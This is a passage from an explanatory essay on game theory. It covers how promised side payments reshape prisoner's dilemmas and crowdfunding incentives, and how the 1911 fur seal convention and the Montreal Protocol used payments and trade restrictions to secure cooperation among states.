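| Player cooperates | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a defector and equally good against a cooperator, so it is only weakly dominant. An outcome with one defector is still an equilibrium, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate loses nothing by defecting. If both cooperate, the payer spends 4 and does not pay the 1.5. To make cooperation strictly dominant, the payer has to promise slightly more, say 2.1 to each player, or 4.2 in all.

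The theorem matters most when the loser's payoff, S, is very low. If S is −100, a flat reward for cooperating would have to exceed 101 per player, or 202 in total. If payments depend on what both players do, the total bill is still only 4, but the payer has to guarantee a larger sum. It must convince each player that it could and would pay them more than 101 if they cooperated and the other defected.

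If mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, the promise costs nothing, because no player gains by defecting from it. In the stag hunt with T = 2.5, promising 1.5 to any lone cooperator makes cooperation dominant, so both players cooperate and nobody collects. Deposit insurance at a solvent bank is a promise of this kind.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's own example is closer to chicken. Two computer users must each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user who is alone on a provider gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If they share a provider, each gets 3 from the fast one or 2 from the slow one. An outsider promises 10 to user 1 if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to user 2 if both choose the slow one. This makes the fast provider the dominant choice for user 1 and the slow one the dominant choice for user 2. They therefore choose different providers, and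 the outsider pays nothing.

An outsider can also use promises to bring about a bad equilibrium at no cost. In the same stag hunt, someone who wanted the players to fail could promise 1 to any player who defects while the other cooperates. This would raise T to 3.5 and make defection dominant. Both players would then defect, so the promise would again cost nothing.

A payer could also aim for a weaker result than dominance. *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs* describes a computer search for changes to a prisoner's dilemma that make mutual cooperation an equilibrium and stop mutual defection from being one. The search found eight such changes, none of which alters the payoffs from mutual defection. In the standard example, a payer could do this by paying both players slightly more than their greed and guaranteeing only one of them against a lone loss. That player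 would cooperate whatever the other did, so the other's best reply would be to cooperate too. The payer would still pay slightly over 4 in total and would save only the second guarantee.

*Game Implementation* (2022) studies the same problem in blockchain services that pay people to settle disputes or report facts about the outside world. The hard requirement to meet in these services is that the payer can observe what the players did, since the blockchain cannot check the facts itself, which is why the services exist.

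### Whether the players would make the promises

The calculation with h = 2.5 took the promises as given. In practice each player would choose their own, and would like to promise as little as possible. The economist Hal Varian makes this choice part of the game in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (1994), where he proposes a two-stage "compensation mechanism". In the prisoner's dilemma, each player first makes a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating. Both see the promises, and then they play the game.

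Varian looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player's choice is a best reply at every stage, even after announcements that nobody actually makes. This rules out empty threats. He finds that mechanisms of this type produce efficient outcomes in many problems where one party's actions affect another, including the prisoner's dilemma.

In the standard example, promises of 2.5 would not last, because each player gains by promising less. If player 2 has promised 2.5, player 1 can cut their own promise to 2.1, and cooperating is still dominant for player 2. Player 1 then gets 3 − 2.1 + 2.5 = 3.4 instead of 3. Both players have this reason to cut their promises until each is exactly 2, the size of greed. T has then fallen to 3 and S has risen to 2, so cooperating is only weakly dominant. The equilibrium relies on players cooperating with a cooperator when they would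 do equally well by defecting.

The result is even weaker when fear exceeds greed. Suppose T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, so greed is 1 and fear is 2. Under Cheng-Zhong Qin's conditions for these equilibria, which Charness and colleagues reproduce, the promises can be anywhere between 1 and 2. If both are 1.5, T falls to 2.5 and S rises to 1.5. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each player still has to trust the other to cooperate.

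Charness and colleagues note that Ziss (1997) showed that players cannot find suitable promises in certain prisoner's dilemmas. One obstacle is that the player who needs the larger payment may face a player who gains little from cooperation. In this example, the number before each comma is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 12 | 0, 13 |
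| Player 1 defects | 14, 1 | 2, 10 |

Player 1's greed is 10, so player 2 must promise at least 10. Player 1 will promise no more than 4 in return, because player 1 loses only 4 if player 2 defects. Player 2 would therefore end with at most 12 − 10 + 4 = 6, but can get 10 by promising nothing and defecting. This kind of promise therefore cannot bring about mutual cooperation, even though that outcome has the highest total, 16, and both players prefer it to mutual defection.

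### When freer contracts prevent cooperation

In the simple version of Varian's mechanism, a promise depends only on what the other player does. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, let players make promises that depend on the whole outcome, including their own choice. They find that this added freedom doesn't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to make.

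The standard example shows why. Suppose each player has promised 2 for the other's cooperation. Player 1 can withdraw that promise and announce two new ones. Player 1 will hand back any payment received from player 2, and will pay player 2 1.1 if player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. These are the payoffs after the new promises:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
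| Player 1 defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is dominant for player 1. Player 2 can see this and cooperates, since cooperating gives player 2 1.1 and defecting gives only 1. In effect, player 1 has bribed player 2 to cooperate while player 1 defects, which raises player 1's payoff from 3 to 3.9 but lowers the total from 6 to 5.

Player 2 could do the same to player 1. Because either player can cancel the other's offers by promising the money back, neither will accept less than they could get if they alone made offers. Jackson and Wilkie call this amount the solo payoff. Here it is 4, T minus the other player's fear, and a player can get as close to it as they like by reducing the bribe towards 1. The largest total is 6, so the players cannot both receive 4, and no set of promises sustains mutual cooperation.

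In symmetric prisoner's dilemmas where mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, free contracting can sustain cooperation exactly when greed is no larger than fear. If greed is larger, the solo payoff, T − fear, exceeds R and mutual cooperation fails. Otherwise, the players can sustain it by each promising the other a payment equal to the other's greed, and neither could get more than R by changing offers. Simple promises, by contrast, work best when greed is larger than fear. When fear is larger than greed, promises equal to greed leave mutual defection as a second equilibrium of the game that follows.

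With three or more players, Jackson and Wilkie's results are more favourable, since an efficient outcome that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the original game can be an equilibrium of the game with promises. But the original equilibria in which no player randomises also remain equilibria, so a group in which everyone defects may keep defecting.

The two-player failure depends on the details of the contracts and the timing of offers. The model doesn't limit what players can promise or let them refuse a payment. A player who could decline to have their money handed back would be harder to exploit. *Alternate contracts for side payments* concludes that two players taking turns making offers achieve more efficiency "of a certain type" than two players making offers simultaneously. The practical implication for contract design is to allow only payments for the other party's cooperation,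 and to exclude payments for tolerating one's own defection.

### What players did in experiments

Two laboratory studies allowed only the simple kind of promise. The first was *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999). Charness and colleagues later tested three games of their own. The table shows the payoffs and how often players cooperated.

| Game | Player 1: T, R, P, S | Player 2: T, R, P, S | Cooperation without promises | Cooperation with promises |
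|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | 9, 6, 3, 0 | 11, 7, 4, 0 | 26% | 50% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 1 | 52, 40, 28, 8 | 60, 52, 24, 8 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 2 | 40, 32, 20, 4 | 60, 52, 24, 8 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 3 | 52, 44, 32, 8 | 44, 36, 28, 0 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

In Andreoni and Varian's game, greed equals fear for each player, at 3 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. If promises can be any amount, the only equilibrium has player 1 promising 4 and player 2 promising 3. At those amounts, neither player's choice affects their own payoff. Because the experiment used whole numbers, there was also an equilibrium with promises of 5 and 4, which make cooperation strictly dominant. Cooperation nearly doubled, but half the choices were still defections. Andreoni and Varian call the support for the mechanism encouraging and report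 signs that people's tastes for cooperation and equity affected their choices.

Charness and colleagues chose games in which fear exceeds greed for both players, so that the promises theory predicts would leave a stag hunt. They ran nine sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 16 students in each. For each game, two sessions allowed promises and one did not. The students played 25 rounds for small sums of money, with a new random partner and role each time, drawn from within a group of four. In game 1, for example, player 1 might promise 12 and player 2 might promise 16, which would give this stag hunt:

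| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| Player 1 defects | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Across the three games, about two-thirds of the pairs of promises students chose made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Students cooperated far more often after those promises than after smaller ones.

Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points lower when at least one promise exactly matched the other player's greed than when both promises exceeded it. An exact match leaves the player receiving the promise indifferent about defecting on a cooperator. Theory predicts that self-interested players will trim their promises, in some games right down to this point, and it treats the indifferent player as willing to cooperate, but real players often weren't. In game 2, where greed was 8 for both players, 27 pairs promised 9 each, and 23 of those pairs cooperated.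 The extra 1 cancels out when both cooperate, so it was a cheap way to remove the indifference.

Equal promises worked better than unequal ones, and promises that narrowed the gap between the two players' final payoffs worked better than those that widened it. After controlling for the size of the promises, Charness and colleagues estimate that equal promises raised the chance of mutual cooperation by 21 percentage points compared with promises that widened the gap. They had not expected equal promises, as opposed to equal payoffs, to matter so much. One explanation they suggest is that identical offers make each player more confident that the other will cooperate.

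These studies don't show that making cooperation dominant produces more of it than a well-chosen stag hunt does. With promises, cooperation in Charness and colleagues' three games ranged from below to well above the rate in Andreoni and Varian's game, and it rose from a lower starting rate. The promises were also smaller relative to the games' payoffs. Strict dominance in Andreoni and Varian's game took promises totalling 9, when mutual defection paid the two players 7 between them. In the later games, promises totalling 18 to 22 were enough to make both players strictly prefer cooperating with a cooperator, when mutual defection paid them 44 to 60. But the two studies used different people, and Charness and colleagues recruited students with high grades or in mathematics and science, so Charness and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. A fair test would give similar people promises of fixed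 size, some large enough for dominance and some not, because when players choose their own promises, the rate of cooperation reflects both how well they choose them and how they respond.

Neither experiment tested Jackson and Wilkie's problem, because players could not offer a bribe that depended on their own defection. Charness and colleagues also warn that cooperation between the parties may hurt everyone else. Firms that would otherwise compete could use the same promises to keep prices high, which is a reason for the law to forbid some side contracts.

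### Bonuses for backers of a project that fails

An outsider's promise can also help a group fund something that all its members would enjoy whether or not they paid. Crowdfunding platforms often use an assurance contract, under which people pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a target. This protects contributors from paying for a project that never happens, but gives them no reason to pledge if they expect the project to fail. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the entrepreneur behind the project pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if it misses its target.

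Suppose a project costs 800 and ten neighbours each value it at 100. An entrepreneur asks each of them to sign a contract to pay 85 if all ten sign. If anyone refuses, the project does not go ahead, and each person who signed receives 5.

| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour signs | 100 − 85 = 15 | 5 |
| Neighbour refuses | 0 | 0 |

Signing is dominant, so all ten sign. The entrepreneur collects 850, keeps 50 after building the project, and pays no bonuses. Without the promised bonus, signing would be only weakly dominant. A neighbour who expected someone else to refuse would have no reason to sign, so universal refusal would be an equilibrium. The bonus costs nothing because, as Monderer and Tennenholtz explain, universal signing was already an equilibrium and the promise only removes the other equilibria.

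Signing is dominant only if every signature is required. Suppose instead that nine are enough and the price is 90. A neighbour who expects all nine others to sign gets 100 by refusing and 10 by signing. If exactly eight others sign, signing gives 10 and refusing gives 0. If fewer sign, signing earns the bonus of 5. The game now resembles chicken. In each equilibrium where nobody randomises, exactly nine people sign and the project goes ahead, but everyone would prefer to be the one who refuses. If several people refuse in the hope that the others will sign, the project fails and the entrepreneur has to pay the bonuses.

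Requiring everyone to sign lets one person block the project. A neighbour who values it at only 60 loses 25 by signing if all the others sign, and so refuses when expecting them to sign. The entrepreneur then owes 5 to each of the other nine. A large group whose members' values are unknown is likely to include at least one such person, so a lower threshold may be better even though signing would no longer be a dominant strategy.

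The bonus can also be too large. If it were 20, nine neighbours would each get 20 if the contract failed and only 15 if it succeeded. They could pay the tenth to refuse and still gain, at the entrepreneur's expense. Signing would remain dominant for each person acting alone, but not if the neighbours could make side payments.

Later work let people choose how much to pledge instead of fixing a price. In Robertas Zubrickas's *The Provision Point Mechanism with Refund Bonuses* (2014), contributors receive a bonus in proportion to their pledges if the total falls short of the target. No particular pledge is dominant, because a person who expects others to cover nearly the whole cost would rather pledge less. But the bonus makes a shortfall unstable. If the total is well below the target, each contributor can earn more by pledging more, until the pledges reach it. The neighbours' project costs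 800 and is worth 1,000 to them in total, so the bonus rate cannot exceed 25 per cent. Above that rate, contributors as a group would get more from narrowly missing the target than from reaching it.

In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested bonuses in the laboratory. They found that bonuses could raise the success rate of campaigns by half or more. Paying bonuses only to people who pledged early worked as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less when a campaign failed. By their calculation, the extra successes could cover the cost of the bonuses. Since participants chose how much to pledge, the results support using bonuses in campaigns where contributing is not a dominant strategy.

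## Paying states for restraint in the fur seal and ozone treaties

States can promise each other money, but they usually have no court or escrow agent to make them pay. Two treaties show how governments have dealt with this problem. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain agreed to end the commercial hunting of fur seals at sea, and the countries that gave up most received a share of the skins from seals killed on land. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and richer members pay the costs of poorer ones. Both treaties also restrict trade, which makes it less profitable to cheat or stay out.

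### Why sealers hunted at sea

Northern fur seals spend most of the year in the open ocean and come ashore in summer to breed on a few islands. About 80 per cent breed on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States bought from Russia along with Alaska in 1867. Russia owned the Commander Islands, and Japan had a small herd on Robben Island. These governments could control seal killing on land, but ships of any country could hunt seals at sea, a practice known as pelagic sealing.

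*The Northern Fur Seal* (Baker, Wilke and Baltzo, 1963) explains why hunting on land and hunting at sea had very different effects on the herd. A breeding bull mates with about 40 females on average, so a herd can lose many young males and still reproduce. Hunters on land could select young males. Sealers at sea killed whatever they could, and 60 to 80 per cent of their catch was female. They also failed to recover many of the seals they shot or speared. A mother leaves her pup for about eight days at a time to feed at sea and nurses only her own pup, so when sealers killed her, the pup usually died too.

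A ship's captain did better by hunting, whatever other crews did. If he spared a seal, another ship could still kill it, and if the other ships stayed at home, he had more seals to catch. The damage to the herd mostly hurt the owners of the breeding islands.

Those owners therefore had a reason to restrain their own captains. According to *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, an editorial in the American Journal of International Law written soon after the signing, the United States banned pelagic sealing by its citizens in 1897 and Russia had done the same for many years, although foreign ships continued to hunt. The other two countries, Canada and Japan, were the ones tempted to defect. Canada, whose foreign relations Britain conducted, had no breeding islands, and few seals bred on Japan's.

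Sealers took almost a million skins at sea between 1879 and 1909, with a peak of 61,838 in 1894. The harvest on land fell as the herd shrank. The company that leased the Pribilof hunt for 20 years from 1870 took 1,977,377 skins, and the company that held the next 20-year lease took only 342,651. Both leases allowed the companies to kill only males, so the land hunt is unlikely to have caused the collapse. The first complete census, in 1912, put the Pribilof herd at 215,900, which scientists later thought was too low.

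Diplomats had been trying to stop the hunt for two decades. In 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris ruled that the United States had no authority over foreign sealers on the high seas. It also imposed closed seasons and a 60-mile protected zone around the Pribilofs, but these applied only to British and American ships. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia agreed to a one-year ban if Britain joined, but Britain declined. Congress twice considered destroying the herd, which would have left the sealers with nothing to catch.

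Negotiators reportedly came close to a deal in 1898, when Britain would have received a share in the American herds and at least half a million dollars, but the talks failed over the Alaskan boundary. Japanese ships entered the hunt in 1901, free of the restrictions that bound the Canadians, and soon 30 to 50 of them were in the Bering Sea each year. A deal with Britain alone had become worthless, and Japan could demand the same compensation as Britain. Paying only those who would otherwise defect carries this danger, because a country can earn a claim to payment by joining the hunt.

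### What each country received

The four governments signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* on 7 July 1911. The convention divided the skins from each year's land harvest as follows.

| Herd | Owner keeps | Canada | Japan | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70% | 15% | 15% | – | – |
| Russian | 70% | 15% | 15% | – | – |
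| Japanese | 70% | 10% | – | 10% | 10% |

Britain also promised 30 per cent of any herd that might settle on its shores. Because the American herd was by far the largest, the United States supplied most of the skins transferred.

The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect. These payments were advances on their future skins, "merely a loan" in the words of the journal's editorial. Britain had asked for compensation for the Canadian sealers' losses, but the Americans refused to buy out a trade they considered unprofitable and bound to destroy itself. The United States insisted on its right to suspend the land harvest altogether. The Americans found the objection to this harder to answer, because during a suspension the Canadians' 15 per cent share would have given them no return for giving up the sea hunt.

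Guarantees dealt with this risk. The United States had to give Britain and Japan at least 1,000 skins each a year, even if that was more than 15 per cent. In any year when it banned commercial killing, it had to pay each of them $10,000 instead, which it could later recover, with 4 per cent interest, by keeping some of their skins. It owed nothing if the herd fell below 100,000. Russia and Japan could suspend their harvests for the first five years. For the last ten, they had to kill at least 5 per cent of their seals annually, within a limit that protected young males, unless their herds became very small. Without this minimum, they could have withheld the other countries' skins simply by not hunting.

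Members banned pelagic sealing in the North Pacific above the thirtieth parallel and closed their ports to ships engaged in it. Any member's officers could seize an offending ship outside another member's territorial waters, but only the ship's own country could try the crew. Indigenous hunters could still hunt seals at sea from canoes with crews of up to five, as long as they used no firearms and did not work for anyone else.

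Members also banned imports of skins taken at sea, and of any skin from the three herds without an official mark showing that it had been lawfully taken on land. The ban applied whatever the hunter's nationality, so ships from countries outside the treaty also lost access to members' markets, including London, whose market price the convention used to value the skins.

No country could leave for the first 15 years. After that, the convention would continue until a member ended it. Members had to give 12 months' notice, which they could do from the end of the fourteenth year.

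### How the clauses changed greed and fear

An invented example shows why the treaty needed several kinds of clauses. Suppose Canada and Japan each earn 2 a year if both hunt at sea, and a country that hunts at sea alone earns 4. The land harvest is worth 60 if neither hunts at sea, 10 if one does and 4 if both do. A country that stops hunting at sea receives 15 per cent of the land harvest under the treaty and nothing without it.

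| Terms | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Import ban that halves the profits of hunting | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shares of the land harvest | 4 | 9 | 2 | 1.5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Shares with a guaranteed minimum of 2.5 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Shares and import ban | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 | −7 | −0.5 |

Without a treaty, hunting is dominant for both countries. Each gets 2 when both hunt and 0 when both stop, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. The island owners lose when both hunt, because the land harvest falls from 60 to 4. That loss of 56 is larger than the 4 that the two fleets earn together, so the owners can pay them to stop and still gain. If the owners pay 30 per cent of the harvest, they keep 42.

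The shares mainly reduce greed. They are valuable when both fleets stop hunting and the herd recovers, but a country that stops alone gets 15 per cent of a poor harvest, so the game becomes a stag hunt. A guaranteed minimum removes the remaining fear. So does the import ban, which is too weak to work alone but makes restraint dominant when added to the shares. The port closures and seizures, like the import ban, make hunting less profitable whatever the other country does.

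The treaty's actual guarantees covered a slightly different risk, that the United States would stop its land harvest, and were worth less when the herd was very small. No clause took skins away from a country that violated the treaty, but a country that cheated risked the collapse of the arrangement and the loss of its future share.

The United States and Russia needed no payment to stop their own ships from hunting seals at sea. They gained from other countries' restraint, so the payments went mainly from them to Canada and Japan. Paying a flat amount to every country that stopped hunting at sea would have meant paying two countries that had already stopped.

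### The herd's recovery and the end of the convention

By 1963 the Pribilof herd had grown from about 216,000 to more than 1.5 million, according to Baker and colleagues. From 1940 to 1962 it yielded an average of 62,300 male skins a year, slightly more than the sea hunt had taken in its best year. NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961) attributes the recovery to a simple policy of protecting females and killing only selected males on land. That policy was decades old on the Pribilofs, but it had failed to save the herd while other hunters were killing females at sea.

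Restraint was less profitable for the United States, the main payer, than these numbers suggest. *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Johnson)* records that the country lost a net $780,872 on its fur seal service in fiscal years 1923 to 1927. Britain and Japan each gained $273,038 over the same period, at no cost to themselves.

Even so, Japan asked in 1926 for a conference to revise the convention. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Grew) of a Conversation* records the Japanese ambassador's informal explanation that the seals were damaging Japan's fisheries. American officials replied, probably wrongly, that the Pribilof seals did not cross the Pacific to Japanese waters. Baker and colleagues report that scientists later believed a third or more of the seals off Japan in winter and spring came from the Pribilofs, although this does not establish how much damage they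 did to the fisheries.

If the complaint was sound, the treaty's success was making cooperation less attractive to Japan. A larger herd meant more skins to share but also more seals eating fish, and the convention provided no compensation for the lost fish.

Japan gave notice on 23 October 1940. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1940) sent Washington Japan's terms for a new agreement. They would have allowed hunting at sea, set a standard of 850,000 for the total number of seals in the North Pacific and ended the sharing of skins. In a telegram the following June, Grew mentioned two other possible motives, the hope of large profits and retaliation for the American decision to end a commercial treaty with Japan. But he pointed out that Japan had given the same reasons for revision for many years. He also expected the profits to be modest, because American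 import rules would probably keep the skins out of the US market.

The convention ended in October 1941. Canada and the United States continued to protect the Pribilof herd under a provisional agreement that gave Canada 20 per cent of the skins. In 1957 Japan and the Soviet Union joined them in a new convention. It again gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent each of the American and Soviet harvests, a kind of payment Japan had rejected in 1940.

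### Why the United States would have cut CFCs alone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost, while people everywhere share the benefit. This resembles a many-player prisoner's dilemma, though whether it is one depends on the size of the costs and benefits.

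In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the costs and benefits to the United States in billions of 1985 dollars. The economist Scott Barrett uses these figures in his book *Environment and Statecraft*.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts emissions alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

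Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, so they depend on the value the agency placed on a life and on long-range projections. But the estimated benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost, which leaves considerable room for error.

In terms of the earlier games, P is 0 and S is 1,352, so fear is strongly negative. The table doesn't give T, the American payoff if the others cut their emissions and the United States did not. Free-riding would have saved the United States $21 billion, so greed would be positive only if American cuts were worth less than that to the country once others had cut theirs. The value of those cuts would have had to fall by more than 98 per cent from what it was when the United States acted alone, which seems unlikely. On these estimates, cutting CFCs was probably a dominant strategy for the United States.

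American policy was partly consistent with this before any treaty existed, since the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. It still had a strong reason to want an agreement, because other countries' cuts would add about $2,200 billion to its net benefit.

Countries such as China and India had different incentives. They used few CFCs per person in the 1980s but expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators, so cheap CFCs were valuable to them. Richer countries had also caused most of the damage until then. If China and India had stayed out of the treaty and expanded production, their emissions could have offset much of the members' reductions.

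### When trade restrictions make joining the best choice

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop importing CFCs and other controlled substances from non-members. They later extended the restrictions to exports and to products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as members.

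A treaty's effect on a country outside it depends on how many others have joined. Suppose 101 identical countries each decide whether to join. A member spends 21 on reducing emissions, and its reductions are worth 1 to every country, including itself. Joining therefore lowers a country's payoff by 20 whatever the others do, so staying out is the dominant strategy, even though each country would be 80 better off if all joined than if none did.

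Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 1, and that members refuse to trade with non-members. If k other countries have joined, a member has k trading partners and a non-member has 100 − k. The gain from joining is

k − (100 − k) − 20 = 2k − 120.

Joining is therefore the better choice once more than 60 other countries have joined. If all 100 others are members, joining yields 80 more than staying out, so the trade restrictions have reduced greed from 20 to −80. The first country to join would lose 120, so the restrictions have also raised fear from 20 to 120. These changes make the game a stag hunt with many players.

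Requiring a minimum number of members can protect the first countries to join. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when 62 countries have ratified it. If fewer than 61 others ratify, ratifying doesn't change a country's payoff. The 62nd country gains 62 from the reductions, spends 21 on its own reductions and loses 39 from ending trade with the 39 countries still outside, which leaves it 2 better off. Every later country gains more than that by joining. Ratifying is now only weakly dominant, as with a crowdfunding pledge that carries no bonus, and universal refusal is still an equilibrium.

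The Montreal Protocol had a condition of this kind. It needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect at the start of 1989. Real countries are not identical, so the point at which joining became worthwhile must have varied. For a country that bought its CFCs or sold its refrigerators in the United States, Europe or Japan, joining would have become worthwhile as soon as those markets closed to non-members. A large country with its own chemical industry could have held out much longer.

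A threat to stop trading also has to be credible, because carrying it out hurts the members too. Barrett argues that it was credible in this case. If members cut production but kept trading freely, factories in non-member countries could expand to supply them. A ban on imports would prevent this, so members had their own reasons to impose one. In the end they hardly needed to, since nearly every country joined.

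### Paying for incremental costs

Trade restrictions alone did not bring in China or India. In London in 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that meet the protocol's limits. They set the fund's first three-year budget at $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

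An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, compared with what a business would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $500,000 on equipment that works with a new coolant. The coolant adds $150,000 to its running costs over the period that the fund covers, and more efficient production saves it $50,000. The incremental cost is then

500,000 + 150,000 − 50,000 = $600,000.

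If a company from an industrialised country owns a fifth of the factory, the fund leaves out that share and pays $480,000. The fund doesn't pay for unrelated improvements, extra capacity, or the conversion of factories built after certain cut-off dates, the first of which was in July 1995. Without a cut-off date, a firm could have built a CFC plant to collect money for converting it, much as Japan had gained a claim on the American herd by entering sealing.

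In the simplest case, a payment equal to the incremental cost removes both greed and fear. Whatever other countries do, the payment cancels the cost of complying, so any benefit the country gets from a healthier ozone layer makes compliance the better choice. Trade restrictions strengthen the incentive. In practice, the fund negotiates amounts with each government, and since the late 1990s it has increasingly paid in instalments that depend on verified reductions in consumption. The 1990 amendment acknowledges, in turn, that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the money.

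Donors had paid in more than $4 billion by the early 2020s, and members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, the largest so far. For comparison, the Environmental Protection Agency had estimated the cost to the United States alone at $21 billion in 1985 dollars. Paying only the countries that would otherwise have stayed out was much cheaper than paying everyone.

All UN member states have ratified the protocol. In 2025 the World Meteorological Organization reported that they had phased out more than 99 per cent of the production and consumption of controlled ozone-depleting substances. According to a 2022 international scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

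Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Payments alone were not enough to secure compliance, which also required monitoring and publicity.

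### Did cheap substitutes explain the success?

Some observers doubt that the treaty's design mattered much. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to regulate. Those firms could also hope to profit from substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. If replacing CFCs was cheap and the main producers wanted to do it, the treaty may only have formalised a change that would have happened anyway.

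This objection is strong for the United States, as the estimates above suggest, but weaker for countries with less to gain from protecting the ozone layer. DuPont's interest in selling new chemicals gave an Indian manufacturer no reason to buy them while older ones were cheaper. Many substitutes were also not ready in 1987, and companies had more reason to develop them once they knew that governments would restrict CFCs. The treaty therefore probably caused part of the fall in costs.

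Low costs and good design also helped each other. The fund was affordable because conversion was fairly cheap, and members could realistically threaten a trade ban because it covered few products. The history of a single treaty can't separate the effects of cost and design, but China and India joined only after they were promised payment, which suggests that cheap substitutes were not enough by themselves.

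The number of countries involved makes the result more surprising. The fur seal convention had only four members. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that when a great many countries are involved, cooperation lasts only if the gains from it are small. This is because a country that leaves is hard to punish. If the others can punish it only by polluting again, they hurt themselves too, and the more they gain from cooperating, the less believable the threat is. Trade restrictions give members another way to punish a country that stays out, so the conclusion need not apply to treaties that have them.

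### Barrett's contrast with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998), Barrett argued that the total benefits of the promised reductions would exceed the costs if countries made them as cheaply as possible. He warned, however, that the agreement might prove very costly and might not even achieve those reductions.

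The United States stood to gain from the ozone treaty but to lose from Kyoto. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the country $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Although the agreement was worthwhile in total, the United States, one of its most important members, had a strong reason to stay out and never ratified it.

Kyoto's rules did little to change this. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period. But it could seek a looser limit for that period or leave the agreement, as Canada announced in 2011 that it would. Countries that had never joined faced no penalty.

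*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) contrasts this record with Montreal's credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. Barrett argues that tighter limits would not have solved the problem. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. A country that can avoid its obligations by staying out has no reason to fear the penalties for breaking them.

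He does not think negotiators could simply copy Montreal's trade restrictions, because restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. Almost every industry uses energy from fossil fuels, so a ban on goods whose production releases carbon dioxide would cover most world trade and be very costly to the countries that imposed it. Payments would also be a much larger burden, since incremental costs are modest for a refrigerator factory but enormous for a national power system.

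The difference in costs also complicates Barrett's comparison. Kyoto had weaker enforcement than Montreal, but it also would have required the United States to make cuts that were far more expensive relative to their benefits. Better enforcement might not have been enough, and American negotiators might have refused to accept it.

Barrett proposes instead to divide the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, so that each can use whatever form of enforcement suits it. Governments have since done this for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto had included them in its general limits. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase them down under that treaty, with trade restrictions on non-members and money from the Multilateral Fund. The United States,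 which had stayed out of Kyoto, ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

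## Games in which defection risks a catastrophe for everyone

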